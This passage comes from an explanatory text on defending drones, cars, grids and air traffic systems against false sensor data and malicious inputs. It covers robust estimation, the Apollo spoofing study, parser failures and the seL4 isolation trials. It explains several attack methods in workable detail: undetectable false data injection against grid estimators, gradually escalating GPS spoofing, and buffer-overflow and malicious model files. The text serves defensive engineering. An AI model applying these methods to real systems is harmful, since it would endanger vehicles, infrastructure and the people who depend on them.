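
Signatures could also expose copies. In the frigate example, if the public site and the commercial supplier had passed on the same signed record, the program could have recognized it as one report. The blog post would still be a problem, because the signature is lost when someone rewords the claim.

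### Stolen keys and missing signatures

Anyone who steals the weather supplier's private key can sign any forecast. If the drones check signed forecasts less strictly than unsigned ones, the signature makes the attack easier. The supplier can revoke the key (declare it invalid), but only after discovering the theft, and every drone must receive the revocation. Galileo can broadcast an authenticated alert instructing receivers to stop using OSNMA. Galileo's target for publishing a notice about a revoked key is 30 hours, and a delivery fleet could make thousands of flights in that time.

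The theft of a signing key also casts doubt on older files. If nobody knows when the key was stolen, engineers have to distrust everything signed with it since the earliest possible date, unless an independent log shows when each signature appeared. Giving each person and server a separate key limits how much data one theft affects.

Many devices can't sign the data they send, including the AIS and ADS-B transmitters on ships and aircraft, and replacing those would take years and international agreement. Older satellite receivers keep working because OSNMA doesn't change the existing signal, but they get no protection from it. The service doesn't yet cover GPS data, and Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, puts that extension after 2027. Until then, a drone that combines Galileo and GPS must either rely partly on unauthenticated GPS data or navigate with fewer satellites.

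Photographs often lose their provenance records for innocent reasons. A website may discard metadata when it shrinks an image, and a screenshot copies only the pixels. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery, and a forger can remove a record that would reveal the forgery.

Rejecting all unsigned data would discard a lot of good data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence program receives 10,000 photographs a day, of which 500 have valid signatures, and that 2% of the unsigned ones are false. The rule would remove 190 false photographs and 9,310 genuine ones, or 49 genuine photographs for each false one. Many of the genuine ones might be eyewitness pictures from old phones, which could be the only images from a war zone.

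A rule that rejects all unverified data also gives attackers a way to stop the system. Someone who can't forge a signature may still be able to damage or remove it, and the receiver will then discard genuine data. A jammer that disrupts reception of OSNMA tags could leave a drone following this rule without an accepted position, even if the drone can still measure the satellites' signals.

The drone's designers could instead let unsigned data make the aircraft more cautious but not less. An unsigned gale warning could then send the drone on a longer route, but an unsigned report of calm air could not cancel a signed warning. An attacker could still delay the drone by inventing gales, but a delay is a much smaller problem than flying into a real gale, provided that the longer route is safe and the battery lasts.

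## Cross-checking several sources

A second sensor measuring the same thing might reveal that a genuine sensor has sent a false reading, which a signature can't do. Amazon had reportedly removed backup landing sensors from its drones before the Pendleton crashes.

### The median of five readings

Suppose a drone has five altimeters, and an attacker can make any two of them report any altitude. The other three read 59.8, 60.1 and 60.3 metres. Averaging all five would be unsafe, because raising one reading by 1,000 metres raises the average by 200 metres. The median, the middle reading when all five are sorted, is much harder to move.

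| False readings | All five in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 59.8, 60.1, 60.3 | 59.8 |
| 0 and 500 | 0, 59.8, 60.1, 60.3, 500 | 60.1 |
| 500 and 500 | 59.8, 60.1, 60.3, 500, 500 | 60.3 |
| 60.2 and 60.2 | 59.8, 60.1, 60.2, 60.2, 60.3 | 60.2 |

The median is third from the bottom. At most two of the bottom three readings are false, so at least one genuine reading is at or below the median. By the same count from the top, at least one genuine reading is at or above it. The median therefore lies within the range of the genuine readings, even when it is a false reading, as in the last row.

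With three false readings, the attacker controls the result. In general, withstanding s false sensors takes at least 2s + 1 sensors.

The attacker can still influence the result within the range of the genuine readings. If the three working altimeters differ by up to 3 metres, two false readings can move the median anywhere within those 3 metres. The median is also less accurate than the average when all five sensors work, with a typical error about 20% larger if the sensors' errors follow a normal distribution. That larger error seems acceptable for a drone that might otherwise shut down its motors in mid-air.

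### Sensors that measure different quantities

Few vehicles carry five copies of every sensor. They have a mixture, such as a satellite receiver, an accelerometer and a camera, whose readings nobody can put in order. Engineers combine them by estimating the vehicle's state, the list of numbers needed to predict its motion, such as its position and speed. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) work out how many false sensors this kind of estimation can withstand. Without noise, their model is

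x(t+1) = A x(t),
y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The sensors' readings are y(t), and the matrix C describes how each reading depends on the state. The attacker adds e(t), which is zero for genuine sensors and can take any value for the others. The attacker controls at most s sensors, which stay the same throughout.

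A system is observable if untampered readings over some period determine its state uniquely. For a drone flying in a straight line at constant speed, one position sensor is enough, because two positions a second apart also give the speed, but a speed sensor alone is not, because the drone could have started anywhere.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that a computer can recover the state despite s false sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. To see why the number is 2s, suppose that two different states could both explain the readings. Each explanation treats up to s sensors as false, so together they reject at most 2s. Both explanations treat the remaining sensors as genuine, so those sensors would have to give the same readings in both states. If those sensors are enough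 to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

Detecting corrupted sensor data is easier than correcting it. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, show that detecting an attack on s sensors requires the system to stay observable after any s sensors are removed, while correcting for the attack requires it to stay observable after any 2s are removed. They point out that error-correcting codes in telecommunications follow the same rule. If any two valid messages differ in at least three symbols, a receiver can detect up to two wrong symbols but correct only one.

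Now give the drone three position sensors and two speed sensors.

| False sensors | Can the computer always detect them? | Can it always correct them? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes, because removing any two sensors leaves a position sensor |
| Two | Yes | No, because removing four could leave only a speed sensor |
| Three | No, because all three position sensors could be false | No |

Suppose three sensors agree on speed, but two report a position 100 metres too far north while the third reports the correct one. The computer can detect the conflict, but it can't determine whether the two matching sensors are wrong or only the third is. It can follow the majority if the designers can safely assume that at most one sensor is wrong. If all three positions shift by the same 100 metres, comparing them reveals no conflict.

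This drone can correct only one false sensor, whereas the one with five altimeters could correct two. No system can guarantee correction when half or more of its sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C allow a system to correct the maximum number of false sensors, which is two out of five. This gives limited reassurance about real machines, because "almost all" refers to matrices whose entries could be anything, while real machines have a particular structure. If the drone's speed varied slightly with its position, speed readings would in theory reveal the position, but ordinary noise would hide such a small effect.

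Designers can sometimes improve the matrices by changing how a local controller steers the machine. Fawzi and colleagues show that this can raise the number of correctable sensors to the maximum while leaving designers almost free to choose how quickly the machine settles. However, the local controller needs sensor data that the attacker can't reach, such as data sent over a wired link.

### Finding the false sensors

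The ideal method in Fawzi and colleagues' paper looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This search is impractical for large systems, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially. A cheaper method minimizes the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For five altimeters, it chooses the altitude x that minimizes

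|y₁ − x| + |y₂ − x| + |y₃ − x| + |y₄ − x| + |y₅ − x|,

and the answer is the median. In more complicated systems, the cheaper method can fail where the full search would succeed. To correct s false sensors, it needs every possible error in the state to show up widely enough that no s sensors account for half or more of the total disagreement.

Noise also makes false readings harder to detect, because genuine sensors no longer agree exactly and a small falsehood can look like ordinary error. Mishra and colleagues' method makes a separate estimate from each group of sensors that could all be genuine. It then accepts a group whose readings stay consistent with that group's own estimate over a long enough period. With high probability, the error is at most slightly larger than it would be if the attacker had disabled the s most useful sensors. No method can guarantee a much smaller error, because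 an attacker can always disable those sensors.

In a simulation with five sensors, two of them under attack, only one of the ten possible groups of three passed the test, and it was the group with no attacked sensors. The attack signals were random, so the mathematical guarantee, which covers any signal, is better evidence than the simulation. The number of groups grows quickly as sensors are added. With 15 sensors, of which five may be false, there are 3,003 groups of ten. A more selective search found a good group among these about ten times faster.

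Later work found the same doubling in harder problems. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) also lets the attacker control r actuators, the motors and other parts that carry out commands. The state must then be recoverable after any 2s sensors are removed, even when any 2r actuators are doing something unknown. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) covers networks in which no single computer collects all the readings. Its method works under the stricter condition that readings from a single moment determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed.

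All these guarantees require a good model of the machine and a correct upper limit on the number of sensors reporting false data. Engineers can test the model, but they have to guess how many sensors an attacker could falsify.

### False readings that agree with one another

Power grid operators estimate the state of their network from many meters, and their software checks for readings that are inconsistent with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that an attacker who exploits the grid's configuration can introduce arbitrary errors into certain parts of the estimate without triggering these checks.

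The attack takes only a few lines of algebra. The readings are

z = Hx + e,

where x is the state, H describes how each meter depends on it, and e is now ordinary noise. The software calculates an estimate x̂, usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared disagreements. It then checks the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those that the estimate predicts. A large residual triggers an alarm.

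The attacker chooses an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual hasn't changed, so the test gives the same result as before, however large c is.

For example, suppose software estimates two quantities, whose true values are x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 20, from three meters that read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The attacker wants the software to estimate x₁ as 11.

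| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Meter 1 + meter 2 − meter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| First meter changed | 11 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| First and third changed | 11 | 20 | 31 | 0 |

Changing only the first meter creates a conflict, but the software can't tell which meter caused it. The estimate spreads the discrepancy evenly, so each meter appears to be wrong by a third of a unit. Changing the first and third meters by 1 produces the same readings as a real x₁ of 11 would. Any two of these meters determine both quantities but one does not, so, by the general rule, the system can always detect one false meter, can't always detect two, and can't correct any.

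Accidental faults rarely make two meters agree on a wrong reading, because both would have to go wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A test that has caught faulty meters for years may therefore miss an attack that makes the false readings match. Similarly, the false ship tracks towards the Strait of Hormuz conflicted with the ships' reported headings, but a forger could have removed that clue by calculating matching headings.

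The attacker must know the relevant parts of H and control every meter that c affects. Defenders can exploit this by protecting a set of meters whose readings are enough to determine the state. If the attacker can't alter meters 1 and 2, any change to meter 3 will conflict with their readings. Protecting only meter 3 isn't enough, because the attacker can add 1 to meter 1's reading and subtract 1 from meter 2's, which leaves their sum at 30. Authentication protects a reading on its way to the control room, but the meter itself also needs protection from tampering.

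### When one source takes over

Self-driving cars commonly locate themselves by combining satellite positions, lidar scans matched to a detailed map, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Many researchers believed that this combination could defeat satellite spoofing in practice. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that belief in *Drift with Devil* on Baidu Apollo's localization software, which has an average error of about 5 centimetres in normal driving.

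The software uses a Kalman filter, a common method for combining measurements. The filter predicts the car's position from the inertial sensors. When a satellite or lidar position arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. In one dimension, the calculation is

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

Here x is the predicted position and z is the measured one. P and R are the variances of their errors, which measure how uncertain each is. The estimate moves halfway from x to z if P and R are equal, but only a tenth of the way if P is a ninth of R. New measurements therefore have the most influence when the filter's prediction is uncertain.

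An outlier test limits the damage from bad measurements. The filter rejects a measurement, or uses only part of it, if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds a limit, usually 3.841, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.96 standard deviations.

This design usually worked well against spoofing. Shen and colleagues took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second window. In 76% of the windows, even the worst attack couldn't shift the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to push the car off a local road. On an artificial drive without noise, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres. Lidar positions arrive five times as often as satellite positions, so they quickly pull the estimate back.

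But in 14% of the windows of the real drive, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It tended to occur when noise or a poor match between the lidar and the map had made the filter uncertain. The filter then gave more weight to the satellite positions, and the false ones pulled the estimate so far that the correct lidar positions failed the outlier test.

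In a hypothetical example, the estimate and the lidar each have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the test rejects lidar positions more than 28 centimetres from the estimate. Once spoofing has moved the estimate 30 centimetres from the true position, the test rejects accurate lidar positions, so they can no longer correct the error caused by the spoofed source.

Shen and colleagues used this weakness to design FusionRipper, an attack from a vehicle that follows the car. The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, so they introduce small errors at first and increase them only once the car starts to drift. Most tests allowed two minutes for the attack, which usually succeeded in about half a minute. The table shows how often it could push the car off the road or into the opposite lane.

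| Test | Off the road | Opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate among six recorded drives, with the best settings for each | 97% | 91% |
| Average rate with settings chosen from other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| One drive, with the steering software responding | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| One drive, with three times the expected spoofing error | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| One drive, with random false positions instead of FusionRipper | 3.7% | 0.2% |

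The second row is a better guide than the first, since an attacker can't know the best settings for a drive in advance. The last row shows that a test with random errors would be misleading, because Apollo's filter resists random false positions very well but fails against those designed to exploit it.

The researchers ran these tests on altered recorded data and on the complete Apollo software in a simulator, without spoofing a real car. In the simulator, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. The researchers assumed that the attacker could place each false position to within about 6 centimetres, or 17 centimetres in the test with tripled errors, but they did not check on a road whether a following vehicle could track the car that precisely. The study is strong evidence of a flaw in how the filter combines its sources, but much weaker evidence that someone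 could exploit it in traffic. It also covers only one production system, because Shen and colleagues found no other that was publicly available.

The flaw is hard to remove because of the rule about 2s sensors. Apollo has two sources of absolute position, the satellites and the lidar. If one is false, guaranteed correction requires the system to be observable without either. The inertial sensors measure only changes in motion, so they can't supply the missing position. The car can use them to estimate its position from the last trustworthy one for a while, but the error grows with time. Comparing the satellite and lidar positions could reveal a conflict, but not always which source is wrong.

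### Defences and attacks on two sensors at once

Shen and colleagues suggest using camera-based lane detection as a separate check. It could detect the car leaving its lane even if the filter places the car in the middle. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. The check would have to allow for planned lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker could target the camera too. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which patterns resembling dirt on the road make lane-centring software steer left.

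Shen and colleagues warn that feeding the camera's position into the same filter would leave the take-over effect in place. Even a perfect alarm would show only that the car's position is wrong, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. They also expected authenticated satellite signals to remain vulnerable to replay attacks, as Galileo's still are.

Similar problems arise when a car combines sensors to detect objects. In the frustum attack, which Gupta and Passerone cite from Hallyburton and others, the attacker keeps the false lidar data consistent with the camera image. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car can match the image while putting the car at the wrong distance. Like the false meter readings, these points fit the relationship that the software checks. Hallyburton's team tested the attack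 on five models that merge data from a camera and a lidar at different stages, from early image features to finished tracks.

A physical object can also fool two sensors without any false signal. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hides a pedestrian from both visible-light and infrared detectors. The patch appears in the images from both cameras, even though they record different wavelengths.

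### What makes sources independent

For security, two sources are independent if corrupting one doesn't help an attacker corrupt the other. Different brand names are weak evidence of independence, so a designer has to look for anything the sources share.

| What the sources share | Example | How one event can corrupt or remove both |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Two makes of satellite receiver | One transmitter spoofs both |
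| Supplier | Two weather services that buy the same readings | One false reading reaches both |
| Software | Two altimeters that run the same code | One faulty update affects both |
| Route | A map update and a hazard warning sent over one radio link | One jammer blocks both |

The earlier calculation with five sources showed that a shared supplier can account for almost all of the risk. Copied news reports can make one false ship track appear to be confirmed three times. Shared software can also remove the benefit of a backup. In 2023, the main and backup versions of a British air traffic system both stopped while processing the same flight plan.

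Some connections between sources are less obvious. For example, if a system uses satellite positions to correct its lidar data, satellite spoofing can distort both. A designer could look for such links by feeding a false value into one source in a test and checking whether any other source changes.

Past errors can also reveal a connection. If n sensors are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces noise only as much as

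n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sensors would. Five sensors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two. A low correlation is weaker evidence of independence than a high one is of dependence, because records from years without attacks can't show what a single attacker could reach.

The limit s should therefore count all the sensors that one attack can corrupt. Suppose a drone has three satellite receivers, a lidar and a camera, and each gives a position along a street. The true position is 0, and a spoofing transmitter shifts the readings of all three receivers by about 40 metres.

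| Method | Values compared, in metres | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate votes | −0.3, 0.1, 39.8, 40.0, 40.1 | 39.8 |
| One vote for all the satellite receivers | −0.3, 0.1, 40.0 | 0.1 |

Treating the receivers as one source gives a nearly correct position. But if the lidar and camera position estimates both rely on the same map, someone who alters the map could corrupt both. The drone would then effectively have only two independent sources, enough to detect a conflict but not to tell which source is wrong.

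Independent sources also differ in accuracy, which limits which errors a comparison can detect. Suppose a car checks its lidar position, accurate to 5 centimetres, against a radio beacon accurate to 3 metres. The designer has to tolerate differences of several metres to avoid constant false alarms, but an error of 0.9 metres is enough to put the car off the road. The beacon could reveal a false position on the next street, but detecting errors small enough to keep the car in its lane requires a second source nearly as precise as the lidar.

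## Isolating the software that handles outside data

Comparing sources can expose a false reading, but some data does harm before it can be compared, by making the software that reads it crash or run an attacker's code. The weak point is usually the parser, which turns incoming bytes into values the rest of the program can use. *HACMS*, an account by the US defence research agency DARPA of a programme on secure vehicle software, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers.

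A typical fault is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Suppose the drone's forecast reader sets aside 16 bytes for the name of a weather station, and a file arrives with a 200-byte name. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the reader copies all 200 bytes, and the last 184 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. A name that is too long by accident puts nonsense there and crashes the program, but an attacker can choose the bytes so that the processor runs the attacker's code.

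A malicious file can look harmless. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a song that Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage prepared in 2011. It played perfectly on a PC, but extra information in the file overflowed a buffer in a car's CD player, and the researchers could then replace the software throughout the car.

Some file formats can carry code by design. Developers often share trained models in Python's Pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. A malicious file therefore attacks the engineer's computer before anyone uses the model. Smith and Ingram report more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository, in early 2024, and more a year later that used the same weakness.

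### The flight plan that stopped two systems

Data can also stop a system when nobody intends any harm. On 28 August 2023, an airline filed a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan complied with the international standard. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted it to another format and added waypoints, the named points that define a route.

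Software at NATS, the UK's air traffic company, then had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It identified the entry point and searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

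The software now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. It disconnected itself to keep a corrupt route from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. They were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

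Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with a typical 800 on a busy day. Restarting the flight-plan software didn't help, because the system that delivered the plans kept each one in a queue until the software acknowledged it, so the same plan came back every time. NATS engineers took more than four hours to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

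NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but Frequentis Comsoft missed this requirement when it wrote the program. The system then processed over 15 million flight plans without receiving one with the combination of waypoints needed to trigger the flaw. An attacker who knew of the flaw could have designed such a route.

Frequentis Comsoft defended the lack of a quarantine for bad plans by saying that later messages update earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt others. NATS added that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault. These are reasonable grounds for stopping the main system but weaker grounds for sending the same plan to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

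### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. It regularly sends these computers files of detection rules, which it treats as configuration data rather than code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes of 19 July 2024.

The definition for one type of rule listed 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. Then a new rule required a particular value in that field, and the program read past the end of the 20-item list into other memory. Because the program was running in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

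CrowdStrike had a separate checker for its rule files, but the checker was also built for 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The company's automated tests had missed the fault too, because they all allowed any value in the last field.

The CrowdStrike rule file that caused a global outage reached computers online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages. If it had first sent this file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

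CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that attackers could not have exploited the bug, and that a third-party review confirmed this. Similar bugs have been more dangerous. In 2014, researchers found that a widely used encryption library was missing a length check. This bug, called Heartbleed, let outsiders read secret keys from a computer's memory without leaving a trace.

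### Links between components and machines

An attacker who takes over one component can use it to send data to the others. A typical car has between 30 and 100 small computers, according to Fisher and colleagues. In 2010, Kohno and Savage plugged into a car's diagnostic port and found that they could replace the software on every computer in it, because the car's internal networks were all connected. Five years later, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee remotely through the unit that connects it to the mobile phone network. They disabled the transmission on a highway, and the demonstration led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

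Many robots pass internal messages through ROS 2, open-source software that lets one program publish data under a topic name and others subscribe to it. A drone's camera program might publish the positions of obstacles, and the planner would subscribe. By default, ROS 2 doesn't check who is publishing, so any program that can join the network could publish a false obstacle position. Developers can turn on authentication, encryption and a list of permissions for each program. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) cites research that found unauthorized publishing and reading of data in ROS, and other work on the trade-off between security and speed in ROS 2.

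MAVLink is a common format for messages between a drone and its ground station. The current version doesn't encrypt messages, so an operator who wants secrecy has to encrypt the radio link separately. It can sign messages, but only if the operator sets this up. Rout and Kumar therefore overstate its security when they describe it as a protocol that provides confidentiality and authentication.

Signing doesn't help much once an attacker controls a drone that holds the key. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarizes a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks used one infected drone to attack other drones or the ground station, which already trusted it. The summary is a reason to examine the ground station's parser, but it gives no test results to show how serious the danger is. A designer should assume that messages from the company's own drones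 can be hostile.

Update channels need particular care because they exist to replace software. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. Smith and Ingram report that the standard installation tool installed the attackers' public copy instead of the real one, and that the package sent user names and files to the attackers. They also warn that a model file in an older format can bypass the safe mode that newer versions of Keras, another framework, have for loading models.

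An update channel should check each update's signature, reject versions with known flaws and try each update on a few machines first. The machines also need a way to return to the last working version without relying on the software that failed.

### Fewer inputs and stricter formats

Removing an input is the simplest protection, because it also removes the parser that could fail. The delivery drone doesn't need a music player, and it may not need its wireless maintenance link in flight. But some inputs can't be removed, such as the flight plans NATS receives.

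For the inputs that remain, designers can define what a valid message looks like and reject everything else. Suppose each forecast record contains a wind speed from 0 to 100 km/h and a direction from 0 to 359 degrees, both in whole numbers. The record fits into three bytes, which can hold about 16.8 million values. Only 101 × 360 = 36,360 are valid, and a test program can try all 16.8 million to confirm that the parser rejects the invalid ones. If the supplier adds a 100-character comment with 95 possible characters in each position, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible comments, far too many to test. It is better to leave the comment out unless the drone uses it.

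A strict format works only if the checker and the program that receives the data define it the same way. CrowdStrike's checker enforced the wrong number of inputs. A strict format can also be ambiguous. The Civil Aviation Authority's review estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share their code with another, so even a perfect format check would have passed the Los Angeles flight plan. Attaching coordinates to every waypoint would have distinguished Deauville from Devil's Lake, which share a code.

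Programmers can prevent buffer overflows by writing the parser in a memory-safe language, which checks every memory read and write. The overlong station name then causes an error the program can handle, instead of overwriting memory. As part of its repair, CrowdStrike added a check of this kind by hand because its program is in C++, which doesn't require one.

A memory-safe program can still stop running. The fault at NATS was in the program's logic, so a memory-safe version could have stopped at the same flight plan. Designers also have to decide what happens after a parser rejects a file. Each drone could keep using its previous forecast until that expires, then land or return to the depot, so that one damaged file can't ground the fleet.

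### Separation and one-way links

Even a carefully written parser may have a flaw, so designers limit what an attacker gains by taking it over. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access it needs for its job. The forecast reader needs to receive files from the supplier and pass numbers to the planner. It doesn't need access to the motor controller's memory, and the operating system can block that access. CaMeL applies the same principle by separating the planner from the model that reads messages.

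CrowdStrike's program had much wider access because it ran in the Windows kernel. The company says this lets it see activity across the whole system and block malware that starts early. It also said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could run without a kernel driver. But kernel access can also make a security program's parser unusually dangerous.

A one-way link, or data diode, enforces separation in hardware. In a common design, one side has only a light transmitter and the other only a light receiver, so nothing can travel back. If the delivery company sends drone positions to a public website over such a link, an intruder on the website can't use it to reach the control room.

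A one-way link that only lets data in can stop an intruder from sending secrets out through it, but it still lets in a malicious forecast. The receiver also can't request a lost message again, so the sender has to send every message more than once. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, sending each one three times cuts the loss to one in a million. A drone in flight has to receive commands and report back, so one-way links are more useful for its ground systems.

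### The helicopter trial

DARPA tried several of these measures together in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, a hired team of attackers (a red team) broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the team could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere they chose.

Little Bird has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which handles the camera and communicates with the ground station. Boeing's engineers divided the mission computer's software into isolated parts. They left the camera software on Linux, an ordinary operating system that they expected to have flaws. They put communication, encryption and mission management into separate components, written in a language that prevents memory errors.

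All of these ran on seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication. In seL4, a component needs a capability for everything it uses. A capability identifies one object, such as a channel to another component, and lists what the holder may do with it. A camera program without a capability for the flight computer's channel can't send anything through that channel, whatever code an attacker installs in the program.

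The kernel's developers proved mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that its C code does only what its specification allows. They also proved three security properties for a suitably configured system:

- A component can never gain more access than the system's policy gives it.
- A component can't change data unless the policy permits it.
- A component can't learn another's data without permission, although the proof leaves out clues from timing, such as how long a task takes.

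Fisher and colleagues report further proofs about the whole system of a small quadcopter used as a test bed. They proved that its software was free of memory errors, dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid, authenticated message that reached it.

The red team had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each assessment in the first two phases.

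| Vehicle | What the red team started with | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Code and documents | Took control in flight |
| Quadcopter with rewritten software | Code and documents | Found no way in |
| Quadcopter and Little Bird with isolated Linux software | The same, plus administrator control of Linux | Could disrupt the camera software, but couldn't escape from Linux or disturb the flight |
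| Little Bird in flight, 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | Compromised some subsystems without affecting safe flight |

DARPA says two test pilots were on board during an attack in flight and noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

One red team's failure in six weeks is unusually good evidence for isolation, because the attackers knew the design and began inside the machine. But it doesn't show that nobody could succeed, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and didn't cover jamming. DARPA says later attempts also failed, including a challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON, but it is reporting on its own programme.

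### The cost of proof

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several verified programs. The table lists four of these programs, with the ratio of proof to code calculated from those figures.

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 person-years |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 person-year |
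| RockSalt, which checks untrusted code before it runs | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 person-years |
| SHA-256/HMAC, which calculates hashes and authentication codes | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |

Proving seL4 correct took 11 of its 13 person-years, and the seL4 team spent another nine on methods and tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a proof of the same strength for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines of high-assurance code would take 88 person-years. The HACMS researchers didn't attempt this, and wrote much of that code in Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety but not correct behavior. DARPA's statement that the HACMS team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines "with formal methods" therefore covers code with guarantees of very different strength.

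The loss of speed was modest. Sending a message between components took 227 processor cycles in seL4, about 10% more than the 206 in a comparable unverified kernel. A shortage of experts may be a bigger constraint. A 2006 study estimated that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in these methods, though more universities have since begun to teach them.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that developers can build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. The claim comes from seL4's own developers, but it is more plausible because the kernel and its proof are open source, so a drone maker doesn't have to pay to develop them again. Boeing's engineers, who weren't specialists in proof, also did most of the work on Little Bird.

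A proof also applies only if its assumptions hold. CompCert is a compiler verified to turn C code into machine code without changing what the code does. In 2011, researchers testing compilers with random programs found bugs in it, all in its unverified parts or its assumptions about the hardware. In the helicopter, only an informal argument connected the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole aircraft. The method is also less useful when safety depends on large components that engineers can't verify, which would include a trained model that decides where to fly.

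Use has spread slowly. DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for drones.

### False data from an isolated component

The red team couldn't leave the camera's part of the mission computer, but it could have sent false data from there through the permitted channel. Little Bird's mission manager checks data from the camera software, but while such a check can reject impossible values, it may accept false data that looks plausible.

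The delivery drone's camera software might propose emergency landing spots, and the mission manager might accept any spot within 50 metres. An attacker who controlled the camera software couldn't stop the motors, but could choose where the drone landed within a circle of about 7,850 square metres. Reducing the limit to 10 metres would shrink the circle to 314 square metres, but would also leave the drone fewer safe places to land in a real emergency.

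A correctness proof doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that software follows its specification. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers proved the correctness of Little Bird's software for determining when it is on the ground, and protected that software with seL4. But if a specification required a drone to stop its motors whenever the altimeter reads zero, a correct program would have repeated the Pendleton crashes. The specification would have to require other evidence of a landing, such as weight on the landing gear.

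Isolating a component would lower its privilege score in the attack surface metric, but the planner would rely on its output just as much. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise describes a type of attack as a threat to both the HACMS approach and in-flight monitoring of a drone's behaviour, if designers use either alone.

### What carmakers must do

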